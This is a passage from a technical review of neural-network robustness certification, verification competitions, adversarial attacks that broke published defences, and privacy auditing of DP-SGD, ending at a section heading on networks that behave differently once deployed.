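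The error then carries into the next layer, where a quantity that is always 0 is bounded only between −0.5 and 0.5. A ReLU there looks unstable, and its two lines add a further gap of 0.25 at zero. Later weights multiply these errors, and the wider ranges make more units look unstable, each of which adds another gap. The bound can therefore become very loose in a deep network even if each individual relaxation is as tight as possible.

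The looseness also depends on how the network is written. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that some of its stable units become unstable. According to Ladner and colleagues, the new network computes the same function, but its properties are harder to verify. A loose bound can therefore reflect how the calculation is arranged rather than how the system behaves.

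### Why exact verification is hard

In the last row of the table, splitting the problem into two cases removed the error completely. Doing this for every unit would give an exact answer for any ReLU network, but the number of cases can double with each unstable unit. One of the oldest benchmarks, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, uses networks with only 300 ReLUs, each with up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of signs.

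A better method might avoid most of these cases, but probably not for every network. Because the problem is NP-complete, a fast method for all ReLU networks would also solve a large class of logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Another competition benchmark turns such puzzles into networks.

Suppose a puzzle asks for values of a, b, c and other variables, each 0 or 1, that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". That condition fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 then and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such unit per condition from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every condition holds. The network also accepts fractions, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if every variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier has to solve the puzzle to decide whether any input makes the first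 output 1 and the second 0.

In practice, the best verifiers use branch and bound:

1. Search for a corruption that breaks the property. If there is one, stop and report it.
2. Calculate a bound with linear relaxation. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable unit and split the problem into two, one for each sign of its input. Some tools split the range of an input instead.
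4. Repeat for each part until every part is proved, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Each split tightens the relaxation, so many branches end early. But a proof that has to cover every combination of signs for just 20 unstable units involves about a million cases.

### What verifiers can do now

The tool α,β-CROWN won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in both 2025 and 2026. It adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines to get the best bound, includes the information from each split in the next calculation, and runs many branches at once on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools and lists 16 benchmarks in the main track. For the 2025 competition, the winning team added a way to discard parts of the problem early, which cut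 the problem size and running time by more than half in one application to control systems.

The main track in 2026 had 13 ranked tools and 24 benchmarks. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions, or 94%. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple, an entry that served as a baseline, runs an attack and then calculates linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks, but the much larger gap in proofs suggests that loose bounds are the main obstacle for a simple tool.

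The 94% does not mean that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use. Tool developers voted on the benchmarks, and the people who proposed the benchmarks chose questions that were neither trivial nor too hard to solve. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 questions, and some of those allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers, which use attention as language models do, had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their corruption limit was 1/255 of the colour range, half the limit for the CIFAR-10 network with 66.04% certified accuracy.

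The language benchmark covered an even smaller part of a system. A large model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network, with 128 hidden units, that classifies them. The proofs do not show that every harmless rewording of a sentence produces numbers within the range the verifier checked.

### How loose the bounds are in practice

*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) compares a provable Lipschitz constant with one estimated from tests, using networks of different sizes. The networks steer a simulated robot around obstacles and improve by changing their own parameters. A gate accepts a change only if it is smaller than the robot's safety margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the robot's path can move for a given parameter change. This bound covers changes to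 the weights rather than the inputs, but the same difficulties arise.

| Parameters | Estimate of L from tests | Provable bound on L | Bound / estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.64 | 53.6 | 7 |
| 768 | 9.32 | 560 | 60 |
| 2,688 | 9.12 | 1,849 | 203 |
| 9,984 | 6.04 | 4,221 | 699 |
| 17,408 | 8.50 | 6,533 | 769 |

The estimate stays about the same while the bound grows 122-fold. For the largest network, the estimate would allow changes of up to 0.0238, while the provable bound would allow only 0.00003. The guarantee holds in both cases if the constant is right, but using the bound means the system has to improve in very small steps.

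The bound may be less than 769 times too high, because Scrivens may have underestimated L. Scrivens estimated it from about 220 perturbations per network, most of them in random directions. If the robot's path were sensitive to only one of 17,408 independent directions, a typical random perturbation would show less than 1% of the true sensitivity. Scrivens multiplied the largest observed value by 2.5 as a precaution, but that factor isn't guaranteed to be enough.

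The choice of proof also greatly affects how loose a bound is. For a network with 240 parameters, Scrivens gives two bounds. A general inequality in which the error can grow exponentially over time gives 3,227, or 378 times the estimate. An analysis of the robot's actual paths gives 112, or 13 times the estimate, which is tighter by a factor of 29. However, this second analysis relies on how the path responds to very small changes in each parameter, so it needs a further argument to cover all changes up to the permitted size.

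Scrivens had no provable bound for a language model with 7.6 billion parameters and used estimated constants with a safety factor of 5. Scrivens acknowledges that calculating a proved constant at that scale is still an open problem.

### Training a network to suit its bound

Researchers can change the network instead of improving the proof. Adversarial training uses a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because its attacks may miss the most harmful corruption. Certified training computes an upper bound on that loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it, which also tightens the bound.

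Networks trained with crude interval bounds consistently beat those trained with tighter relaxations. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to tighter bounds being harder to optimize. A training bound can be loose at the start if training with it leads to a network for which it is tight, and interval bounds do this well.

Exact interval bounds require severe restrictions on the network. For two layers without ReLUs, the bounds are exact only if all paths from any one input to any one output contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, in a network of this kind with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, only 199 of the 10,000 signs in the combined matrix can vary freely. Such a network cannot represent many useful functions.

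Current methods therefore use interval bounds more sparingly. Some apply them only to small boxes inside the allowed region, and others mix them with adversarial training. The training loss may then no longer be a true upper limit, but this doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with one of these mixed methods. The first is the CIFAR-10 network with the bound of 33.96%, and the others had the same time limit:

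| Images and corruption limit | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

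Ordinarily trained networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so even the better of the two standard CIFAR-10 networks loses over 11 percentage points of accuracy. The network for a limit of 8/255 loses about 38 points. Its bound is nearly tight, since its worst-case accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%, but it still gets most images wrong under worst-case corruption. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained networks keep 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but nobody has certified that figure.

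The wide network at 2/255 is an example of how the verifier can affect a comparison. Its certified accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but the verifier left more than twice as many images undecided for the wide network. Worst-case accuracy could be as high as 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the standard one, so we don't know which is more robust. Mao and colleagues found that extra width improved certified accuracy in their experiments, but we can't confirm or refute that from the table.

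### Building the constant into the network

Another way to get a tight bound is to design every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1 at any depth, and the certificate requires only one ordinary run of the network. These layers usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal: a penalty during training, which makes them only approximately orthogonal; a formula that turns any set of parameters into an orthogonal matrix; and training steps that move only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

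In the plot around a CIFAR-10 image, a network of this type has a margin of only 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of 0.24. ResNet-56 has a margin 30 times as large, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of 0.07. A large margin indicates robustness only if the Lipschitz constant is small.

A small constant does not guarantee a useful certificate either, because the margins may be close to zero. Training therefore has to favor large margins, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. El Mhamdi and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2017. When they gave the function inside each neuron a very gentle slope, failures did little damage, but the network did not learn to recognize digits even after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

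More data helps somewhat. Brau and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, and other studies in which computer-generated images added as much as 8%.

These networks have recently become much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They replaced the usual image filters with orthogonal matrices and shifts of the image, neither of which can amplify a change. At a corruption length of 1, certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks. Size alone therefore no longer limits this approach, but attention still does. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks for images.

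## Why do measured errors come out low, and what happened when testers tried harder?

A high bound accounts for only one side of the gap between a bound and a measured error. On the other side is the test, which may have found only a small part of the damage that the allowed corruptions can do. Several habits keep measured errors low:

- Testers report an average when the claim concerns a maximum. If nine kinds of corruption each cause an error of 0.02 and a tenth causes 0.80, the average is about 0.10, an eighth of the worst case.
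- They use random corruption in place of an adversary. Suppose a score adds or subtracts 3,072 colour values, and a corruption can move each value up or down by 0.01. An adversary who moves every value in the harmful direction shifts the score by about 31. Random moves mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.55.
- Their attack searches badly. If 90 of 100 images have a harmful corruption and the search gets stuck on 60 of them, the measured error is 30% instead of 90%.
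- They run too few trials. Suppose a privacy audit trains 100 models with a certain record and 100 without it. Even an attack that always guesses correctly can then establish a privacy loss of only about 3.5 at 95% confidence. Establishing a loss of 8 would take about 9,000 models of each kind.

A test can also leave out the corruption, as seems to have happened at the two lowest settings in the Latent Posterior Factors table. All of these lower e without changing w, so they make the ratio to bound look better.

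### Large random noise and tiny chosen changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and chosen corruption on the same images. They trained small networks to tell two classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and used an attack to look for a small change that flips the answer. For each image on which the attack succeeded, they then drew 2,000 random changes that were up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the change the attack had found. They counted the image as fooled if even one of the 2,000 flipped the answer. The typical results on test images were:

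| Images | Fooled by the attack | Fooled by noise up to 2 times as long | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |

The last three columns are shares of the images on which the attack fooled the network. The contrast was greater for two ready-made networks that sort ImageNet's larger photographs into 1,000 classes. The attack fooled them on 94% and 97% of images, but noise ten times as long fooled them on only 2.5% and 1.4% of those images.

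The reason is geometric. Close to an image, we can treat the boundary between two classes as a flat surface at distance d. Only the part of a change that points at the boundary helps to cross it. An adversary puts the whole change into that direction, but a random change of length r spreads over all n directions, so the part that points at the boundary is typically only about r/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so √n is about 55, and a random change of length 5d typically covers only about 9% of the distance to the boundary.

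Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that a random change from a ball of radius r crosses the boundary:

chance of crossing ≤ ½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 10⁻¹⁹² when r is twice d, and about one in 10 million when r is ten times d.

The formula predicts that noise reaching ten times the distance found by the attack will succeed within 2,000 draws on at most 0.02% of images, but in the experiments it succeeded on about 41%. Real boundaries curve, which may explain part of the difference. The result also depends on how well the attack searched, because it may have missed the nearest point on the boundary. If the boundary were half as far away as the attack suggested, the noise would reach 20 times the true distance, and 2,000 draws would almost certainly include one that crosses it.

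An accurate classifier usually keeps its images a little way from the boundary, and Sutton and colleagues show that this small margin hides the weakness. If typical images lay almost on the boundary, random noise would often push them across it and testers would notice. Adding random noise to the training images left the networks about as easy to attack and much less accurate.

### Defences that failed when the attacks improved

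Testers who use an attack can still measure a low error. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises the network's loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps in that direction and moves the image back whenever it leaves the allowed region. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the attack fails even though harmful corruptions still exist.

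Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of robustness against an adversary who knows the whole network, but without a proof. Seven of them made gradients useless, deliberately or by accident. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the corruption limits that the designers themselves had set. Some of the results were:

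| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image first | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but treated each jump as a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. This approximation was good enough to find images that the network misclassified. Under attack, a network that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less accurate than one that used adversarial training alone,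 which kept 47% accuracy.

The resizing defence relied on randomness, since a gradient calculated for one random resizing is a poor guide to the next. Its designers had attacked a small fixed set of resizings and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random resizings, and the model's accuracy fell to zero.

In the designers' own tests of the adversarially trained thermometer network, harmful images made for a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack left it at 80%. An adversary with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack must have been searching badly. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. The others are that a single large step works better than many small ones, that random sampling finds harmful images the attack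 missed, that a larger corruption limit does not help the attack, and that even unlimited corruption does not reduce accuracy to zero.

Researchers then began to use the five signs as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that the signs miss some cases of useless gradients, so a defence can show none of the signs and still have the problem. Athalye and colleagues had given the same warning when they proposed the signs.

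### AutoAttack and current practice

Testing was difficult partly because every tester had to tune the attack by hand. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third looks for the smallest change to the image that makes the model misclassify it, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

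The two versions of PGD try to increase different quantities, because the usual one can fail simply due to the scale of a network's scores. If a network scores the right class 110 points above the others, the others get a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, and the attack stays at its starting point. Dividing all the scores by 10 would restore the gradient without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein's second version therefore uses a quantity that rescaling the scores doesn't change.

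AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of 49 networks from recent papers on defences. The drop was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. In the one exception, the results differed by 0.03 points, and the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation. Accuracy also fell in all nine tests of defences that use randomness, and the drop was more than 10 points in seven of them.

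The paper that introduced one CIFAR-10 network reported 31.4% accuracy under attack. One of the four attacks left accuracy at 89.48%, and two others reduced it to zero. The measured error for the same network and corruption limit was therefore about 11%, 69% or 100%, depending on the attack.

Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy, in many cases only a few points. The best-known one fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The most resistant network for handwritten digits had been trained for certification, and a verifier had proved that its accuracy under attack was at least 93.32%. Its designers had measured 96.38%, and AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. Most of the original gap between the measured error and the proven bound on error came from the weak test, because the bound stayed at 6.68% while AutoAttack raised the measured error from 3.62% (54% of the bound) to 6.04% (90%).

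AutoAttack is now a common standard. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). RobustBench lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of each defence's robust accuracy, since another attack sometimes lowers accuracy further. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for a new defence.

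A good evaluation also includes an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final with full knowledge of it. Athalye and colleagues advise testers to combine attacks image by image. If one attack breaks the first 40 of 100 images and another breaks the next 40, each leaves 60% accuracy on its own, but an adversary using both leaves only 20%. They also reject limits on the adversary's computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the network more robust.

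Not everyone follows this advice. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, review recent defences that adapt a network while it is in use, and report that these quickly fall to stronger, tailored attacks and that their designers rarely test them with AutoAttack or its components. They are promoting a rival method, but the pattern they describe is much the same as in 2018.

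### How a privacy audit works

Breaking a defence shows that the earlier test was weak, but it usually doesn't show how much damage is still undiscovered. Privacy research has come closer to showing this, because it has both carefully refined bounds and attacks that can use every capability the proofs allow an attacker.

Written as a formula, a privacy loss of at most ε means that the following holds for every set S of possible results and for any two datasets that differ in one record:

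P(result in S with one dataset) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result in S with the other) + δ

Here δ is the allowance for rare events, for example 0.00001. DP-SGD achieves this by repeating four steps:

1. Form a batch by including each record with a fixed probability.
2. Calculate the gradient for each record in the batch, and shorten it to a length of C if it is longer.
3. Add up the gradients, and add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every coordinate.
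4. Divide the total by the batch size and use the result to update the weights.

One record can move the total by at most C, and noise of a similar size hides that shift. A larger σ means more noise and a lower ε. The proof calculates the privacy loss for a single round, then combines the losses from all rounds. It allows for an adversary who knows every other record and sees every noisy update.

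An auditor takes the adversary's place and tries to tell which models were trained with a planted record, called a canary. If the auditor flags a fraction h of the models trained with the canary and a fraction a of those trained without it, the definition requires ε to be at least ln[(h − δ)/a]. Tramèr and colleagues calculated their lower limit of 2.8 this way, using cautious estimates of h and a to allow for chance.

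Even a perfect attack can give a low figure in this calculation. Nasr and colleagues discuss a method that adds normally distributed noise and has a true ε of 1. If the attacker accepts false alarms on 23% of the models trained without the canary, no attack can flag more than about 31% of the models trained with it. The logarithm of 31/23 is only 0.3, so a tester might conclude that the bound of 1 is far too pessimistic. But only one level of normal noise fits both rates, so an auditor who knows that the noise is normal can work back to ε = 1. Nasr and colleagues got a tight estimate this way from 1,000 observations, whereas the general formula needed 100 million.

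### What happened to the early gaps

*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) tested whether the bounds for DP-SGD are too high by giving the auditor all the powers that the proof assumes an adversary has. The measured privacy loss then matched the bound, so proving a tighter bound for DP-SGD requires further assumptions about the adversary. When the auditor had only realistic powers, the measured loss stayed below the bound.

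The match required a very artificial dataset. Nasr and colleagues explain that the auditors compared models trained on no data with models trained on a single record, and needed thousands of training runs. In their own 2023 audits, Nasr and colleagues let the auditor see every update, used ordinary image datasets, and needed only two training runs.

An auditor who sees only the finished model detects less privacy leakage, but this gap has also shrunk. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, noticed that the privacy proof holds for any starting weights, so an auditor can choose the ones that expose the canary most.

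| What the auditor can do | Proved limit on ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|
| See every update (2023, CIFAR-10) | 8 | 5.80 to 7.12 |
| See only the finished model (2023, one network) | 8 | about 1.6 |
| Also choose the starting weights (2024, 1,000 training records) | 10 | 6.95 and 7.21 |
| Also choose the starting weights (2024, full datasets) | 10 | 4.96 and 6.48 |

Someone other than the trainer could realistically choose the starting weights if the trainer begins with a model somebody else published, but this is much less realistic if the trainer picks them at random. The gap for an ordinary outsider therefore remains unexplained.

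### Where gaps remain

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) review what audits still lack. A good audit should need few training runs, test the software as people use it, and get close to the bound. Auditors have come close to the bound with few runs for simple methods, but Annamalai and colleagues conclude that this is still a long way off for DP-SGD in realistic use, even with a strong adversary. Part of the difficulty lies in the proofs, because many programs shuffle the records and work through them in order instead of drawing each batch at random, and there is no tight analysis of what shuffling reveals.

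The review also states that if an auditor finds no violation, users can be assured at some level of confidence that the software keeps its promise. This is wrong, or at least badly put, because the confidence level limits the chance that an audit wrongly flags correct software, not the chance that it misses a real leak. Annamalai and colleagues give a counterexample themselves when they point out that an auditor who always approves would satisfy their definition of a correct audit.

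Audits that need only one training run have limits that better attacks cannot remove. In such an audit, the auditor plants many canaries at once, including or leaving out each one by the toss of a coin, and then guesses the tosses from the finished model. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, give three simple programs with no privacy at all, for which ε is infinite, that defeat even the best possible audit of this type:

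- One program publishes a single record chosen at random. An auditor who has to guess about many records knows nothing about the rest.
- Another publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise nothing. If that probability is 1%, the auditor's guesses are right 50.5% of the time on average, which corresponds to an ε of 0.02.
- The third publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of zeros and ones is odd or even. Somebody who knows all the other entries can work out the last one, but the auditor does not know them.

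A one-run audit therefore measures how well a method protects an average record in a typical run, while ε concerns the worst record and worst run. Keinan and colleagues find that the third problem matters most for DP-SGD, because its updates mix the effects of many records. Repeated audits of a single record approach the true ε for any method, but they can take thousands of runs.

### A close match with the wrong procedure

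*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) showed that even a measured loss close to the bound can mislead. According to the paper, the usual proofs cover the noisy total from step 3 of DP-SGD but leave out the division in step 4. That division matters because the number of records affects the result.

Suppose that every batch includes the whole dataset, which has either 100 or 101 records. Dividing by 101 instead of 100 makes the noise about 1% smaller. Nobody could see this in a single number, but a network with a million weights provides a million samples of the noise, enough to estimate its size to within about 0.07%. An adversary who knows the other records can then tell from the noise alone whether the extra record was there. (Dividing by a number that does not depend on the data would be harmless.)

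The problem therefore grows with the size of the network. In one of Wang and colleagues' calculations, an attacker who misses half of the cases raises false alarms on fewer than 20% of the others, while the claimed guarantee implied more than 40%. They also audited single training rounds in the software of four published methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library. All four leaked more than the claimed guarantee allows. The audits used small datasets because of the cost. One record changes the divisor most in a small dataset, so it is less clear how much these methods leak in ordinary use.

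Earlier audits had missed this because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they mostly tested the procedure without the division, the same simplification used in the proofs. The close match between their results and the bound was good evidence that the analysis of the simplified procedure was tight, but not that the bound holds for the software people run.

### Designing for a low measurement

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues used a filter to bring the audited privacy loss of DP-SGD down to about zero. Their motivation was the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy. They note that private training with an ε of about 1 has reached only 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that accuracy above 80% took an ε of about 8. If the true privacy loss were much lower than the bound, trainers could have both a useful model and good privacy.

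The filter's score for each record depends on the other records only through the privately trained model. Two datasets that differ in one record therefore differ in at most one record after filtering, and the old bound still holds. Modi and colleagues also built canaries to get past the filter, and the audited loss was still lower than without the filter. This makes their test considerably stronger than most of the designers' tests from 2018.

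Modi and colleagues propose that designers should aim for a low audited loss as well as a low bound. This could weaken the evidence from audits, because a low result may show only that designers chose a method that suits the known audits. Modi and colleagues accept that the measure will shift over time and hope that auditors will respond with stronger tests, which is roughly how research on image defences progressed.

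A trainer can prevent the strongest attacks by keeping the intermediate models secret, and researchers have proved that in some settings an adversary who sees only the final model learns much less. A similar proof for the filtered method would support the optimistic reading far better than another failed audit.

### Why 3.41 is not yet a measure of conservatism

The same question arises for certificates that give a safe distance. In Zhang and Frank's study of July 2026, an attack needed 3.41 times the certified distance, on average, to shift the estimated angle of a digit by more than 10 degrees. They describe this as "consistent conservatism". But the figure splits into two factors, just as the ratio of measured error to bound does:

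attack distance / certified distance = (attack distance / true distance) × (true distance / certified distance)

If both factors contributed equally, each would be about 1.85. The ratio measures how loose the certificate is only if the attack is strong enough that the first factor is close to 1.

The attack may have been too weak. The average attack distance was 0.504, equivalent to changing a single pixel by half of its range. Yet on 18 of the 100 images, the attack found nothing up to a distance of 5, equivalent to turning 25 pixels from black to white. Those images may be unusually stable, but failure at a very large corruption limit is also one of the warning signs from 2018. The certified prediction is also an average over random noise, so an attacker has to estimate its gradient from samples. Poor estimates of this kind made several early randomized defences look robust.

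Certified classifiers show similar gaps, of a factor of two or more, but those gaps also depend on attacks, so the comparison doesn't help much, though Zhang and Frank find it reassuring. The two attacks that succeeded inside the certified distance, one at only 39% of it, are more informative, because any success within that distance contradicts the certificate, however weak the attack.

Zhang and Frank could check this better by running the same attack on their artificial functions, where they know the true distances, and measuring how far it overshoots. If it landed close to the true distances, the conservative reading would become more plausible, although a neural network is probably harder to search. They could also give the attack more steps and more starting points on the digit images. If the factor of 3.41 then fell, at least part of it would have come from the attack overshooting.

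## Can a certificate pass while the system fails?

Zhang and Frank's certificates allow for a small rate of failures, but many others are supposed to hold without exception. If an attack breaks one of those, the mathematics may be wrong, as in the √K step of the Latent Posterior Factors proof. The proof may also be correct while the running program violates one of the proof's assumptions. Sometimes the certificate holds and the system still fails, because the certified property isn't the one the user needs.

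### A certifier that approved almost everything

In 2021 Klas Leino and colleagues published a method for training robust networks and a program that certifies the networks' answers using the margin and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray report three ways to make the program certify answers that are not robust.

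Researchers started with an ordinary network for handwritten digits that had 98.45% accuracy and no robustness training. They repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled all the weights in the last layer. These changes cancel, so the network's function and true constants stayed the same. But the program mishandled very small weights, computed tiny constants, and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% for corruptions up to a length of 1.58.

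Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that length for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified. The program's bound on the error was 1.58% (the match with the corruption length is a coincidence), but the measured error was at least 86.8%. Exposing the fault required running an attack, though an ordinary one was enough.

The program also approved any answer in which all the classes had exactly the same score, even though the slightest change decides the winner of a tie. Tobler and colleagues showed that an adversary who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie, and the program will certify it at any corruption size. The third fault came from rounding, which turned the constants of networks with extremely small weights into zero.

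### Why power iteration makes certificates too large

Even without bugs, the program can underestimate a layer's constant, which could let an unsafe system pass. The constant is the largest factor by which the layer's matrix M stretches any vector. To estimate it, power iteration starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by M and then by the transpose of M, which turns the vector towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which M stretches the final vector, so it approaches the constant from below.

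Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration instead, which approaches from above. It replaces the matrix with its transpose times itself, several times over. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the maximum stretch, and undoes the repeated squaring by taking further roots. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, the true constant is 2, and the two methods give these estimates (with power iteration starting at (0.1, 1)):

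| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.015 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.189 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.777 | 2.001 |
| 3 | 1.982 | 2.000 |

If power iteration started at (0, 1), it would return 1 at every step. Underestimating the constant makes the certified distance too large. If the estimate is 5% too low in each of ten layers, the certified distance is 67% too large.

For normally trained networks, the error can be tiny. Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with tools for checking proofs that a program is correct. On a robustly trained digit network, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the older program. The bug and the altered weights therefore caused the 98.42% case, not power iteration itself.

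### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

The Dafny certifier calculates with exact fractions, and its proof assumes that the network does too. But deployed networks round almost every result, usually to 32 bits. A rounded network doesn't have a Lipschitz constant, because two inputs can be extremely close and still produce rounded outputs a fixed distance apart.

Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, but the slack does not always absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates on the three image classifiers from the Dafny study and stopped after finding 30 for each network. These involved corruptions of length between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At the usual corruption limits, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

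Murray then gave the adversary control of the weights. In the digit network, Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a neuron's value of 3.14 becomes 1,000,003.125, and subtracting the million doesn't restore the lost digits.

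The altered network still classified 98.33% of the images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those approved images, Murray found another image within the limit that the network classifies differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of the certificates the CIFAR-10 network received. The search may have missed other false certificates.

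Murray's solution is to keep the exact network's constant L and make a separate allowance for rounding. The check becomes:

margin at the input > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

Here ε is the corruption limit, E₁ is the most that rounding can change the margin at the original input, and E₂ is the most that rounding can change it at any input within the limit. The margin that the program reports, minus E₁, is a lower bound on the exact margin at the original input. Subtracting L × ε gives a lower bound on the exact margin after any corruption within the limit, and then subtracting E₂ gives a lower bound on the rounded margin after that corruption. If the result is positive, no corruption within the limit can change the deployed network's answer.

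The allowances come from working through the layers. Each layer can amplify the rounding error it receives, by slightly more than its constant, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. This again multiplies worst cases, so Murray offers a tighter version for use before deployment. It also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the 32-bit results differ. The share of test images with a certificate was as follows:

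| Images and corruption limit | Exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The new check rejected all the false certificates Murray had found. But it certified no images for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a problem because large models often use low precision. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt, which has one to two billion parameters, relies on reduced precision to keep its training affordable, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout the process.

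### Networks that behave differently once deployed

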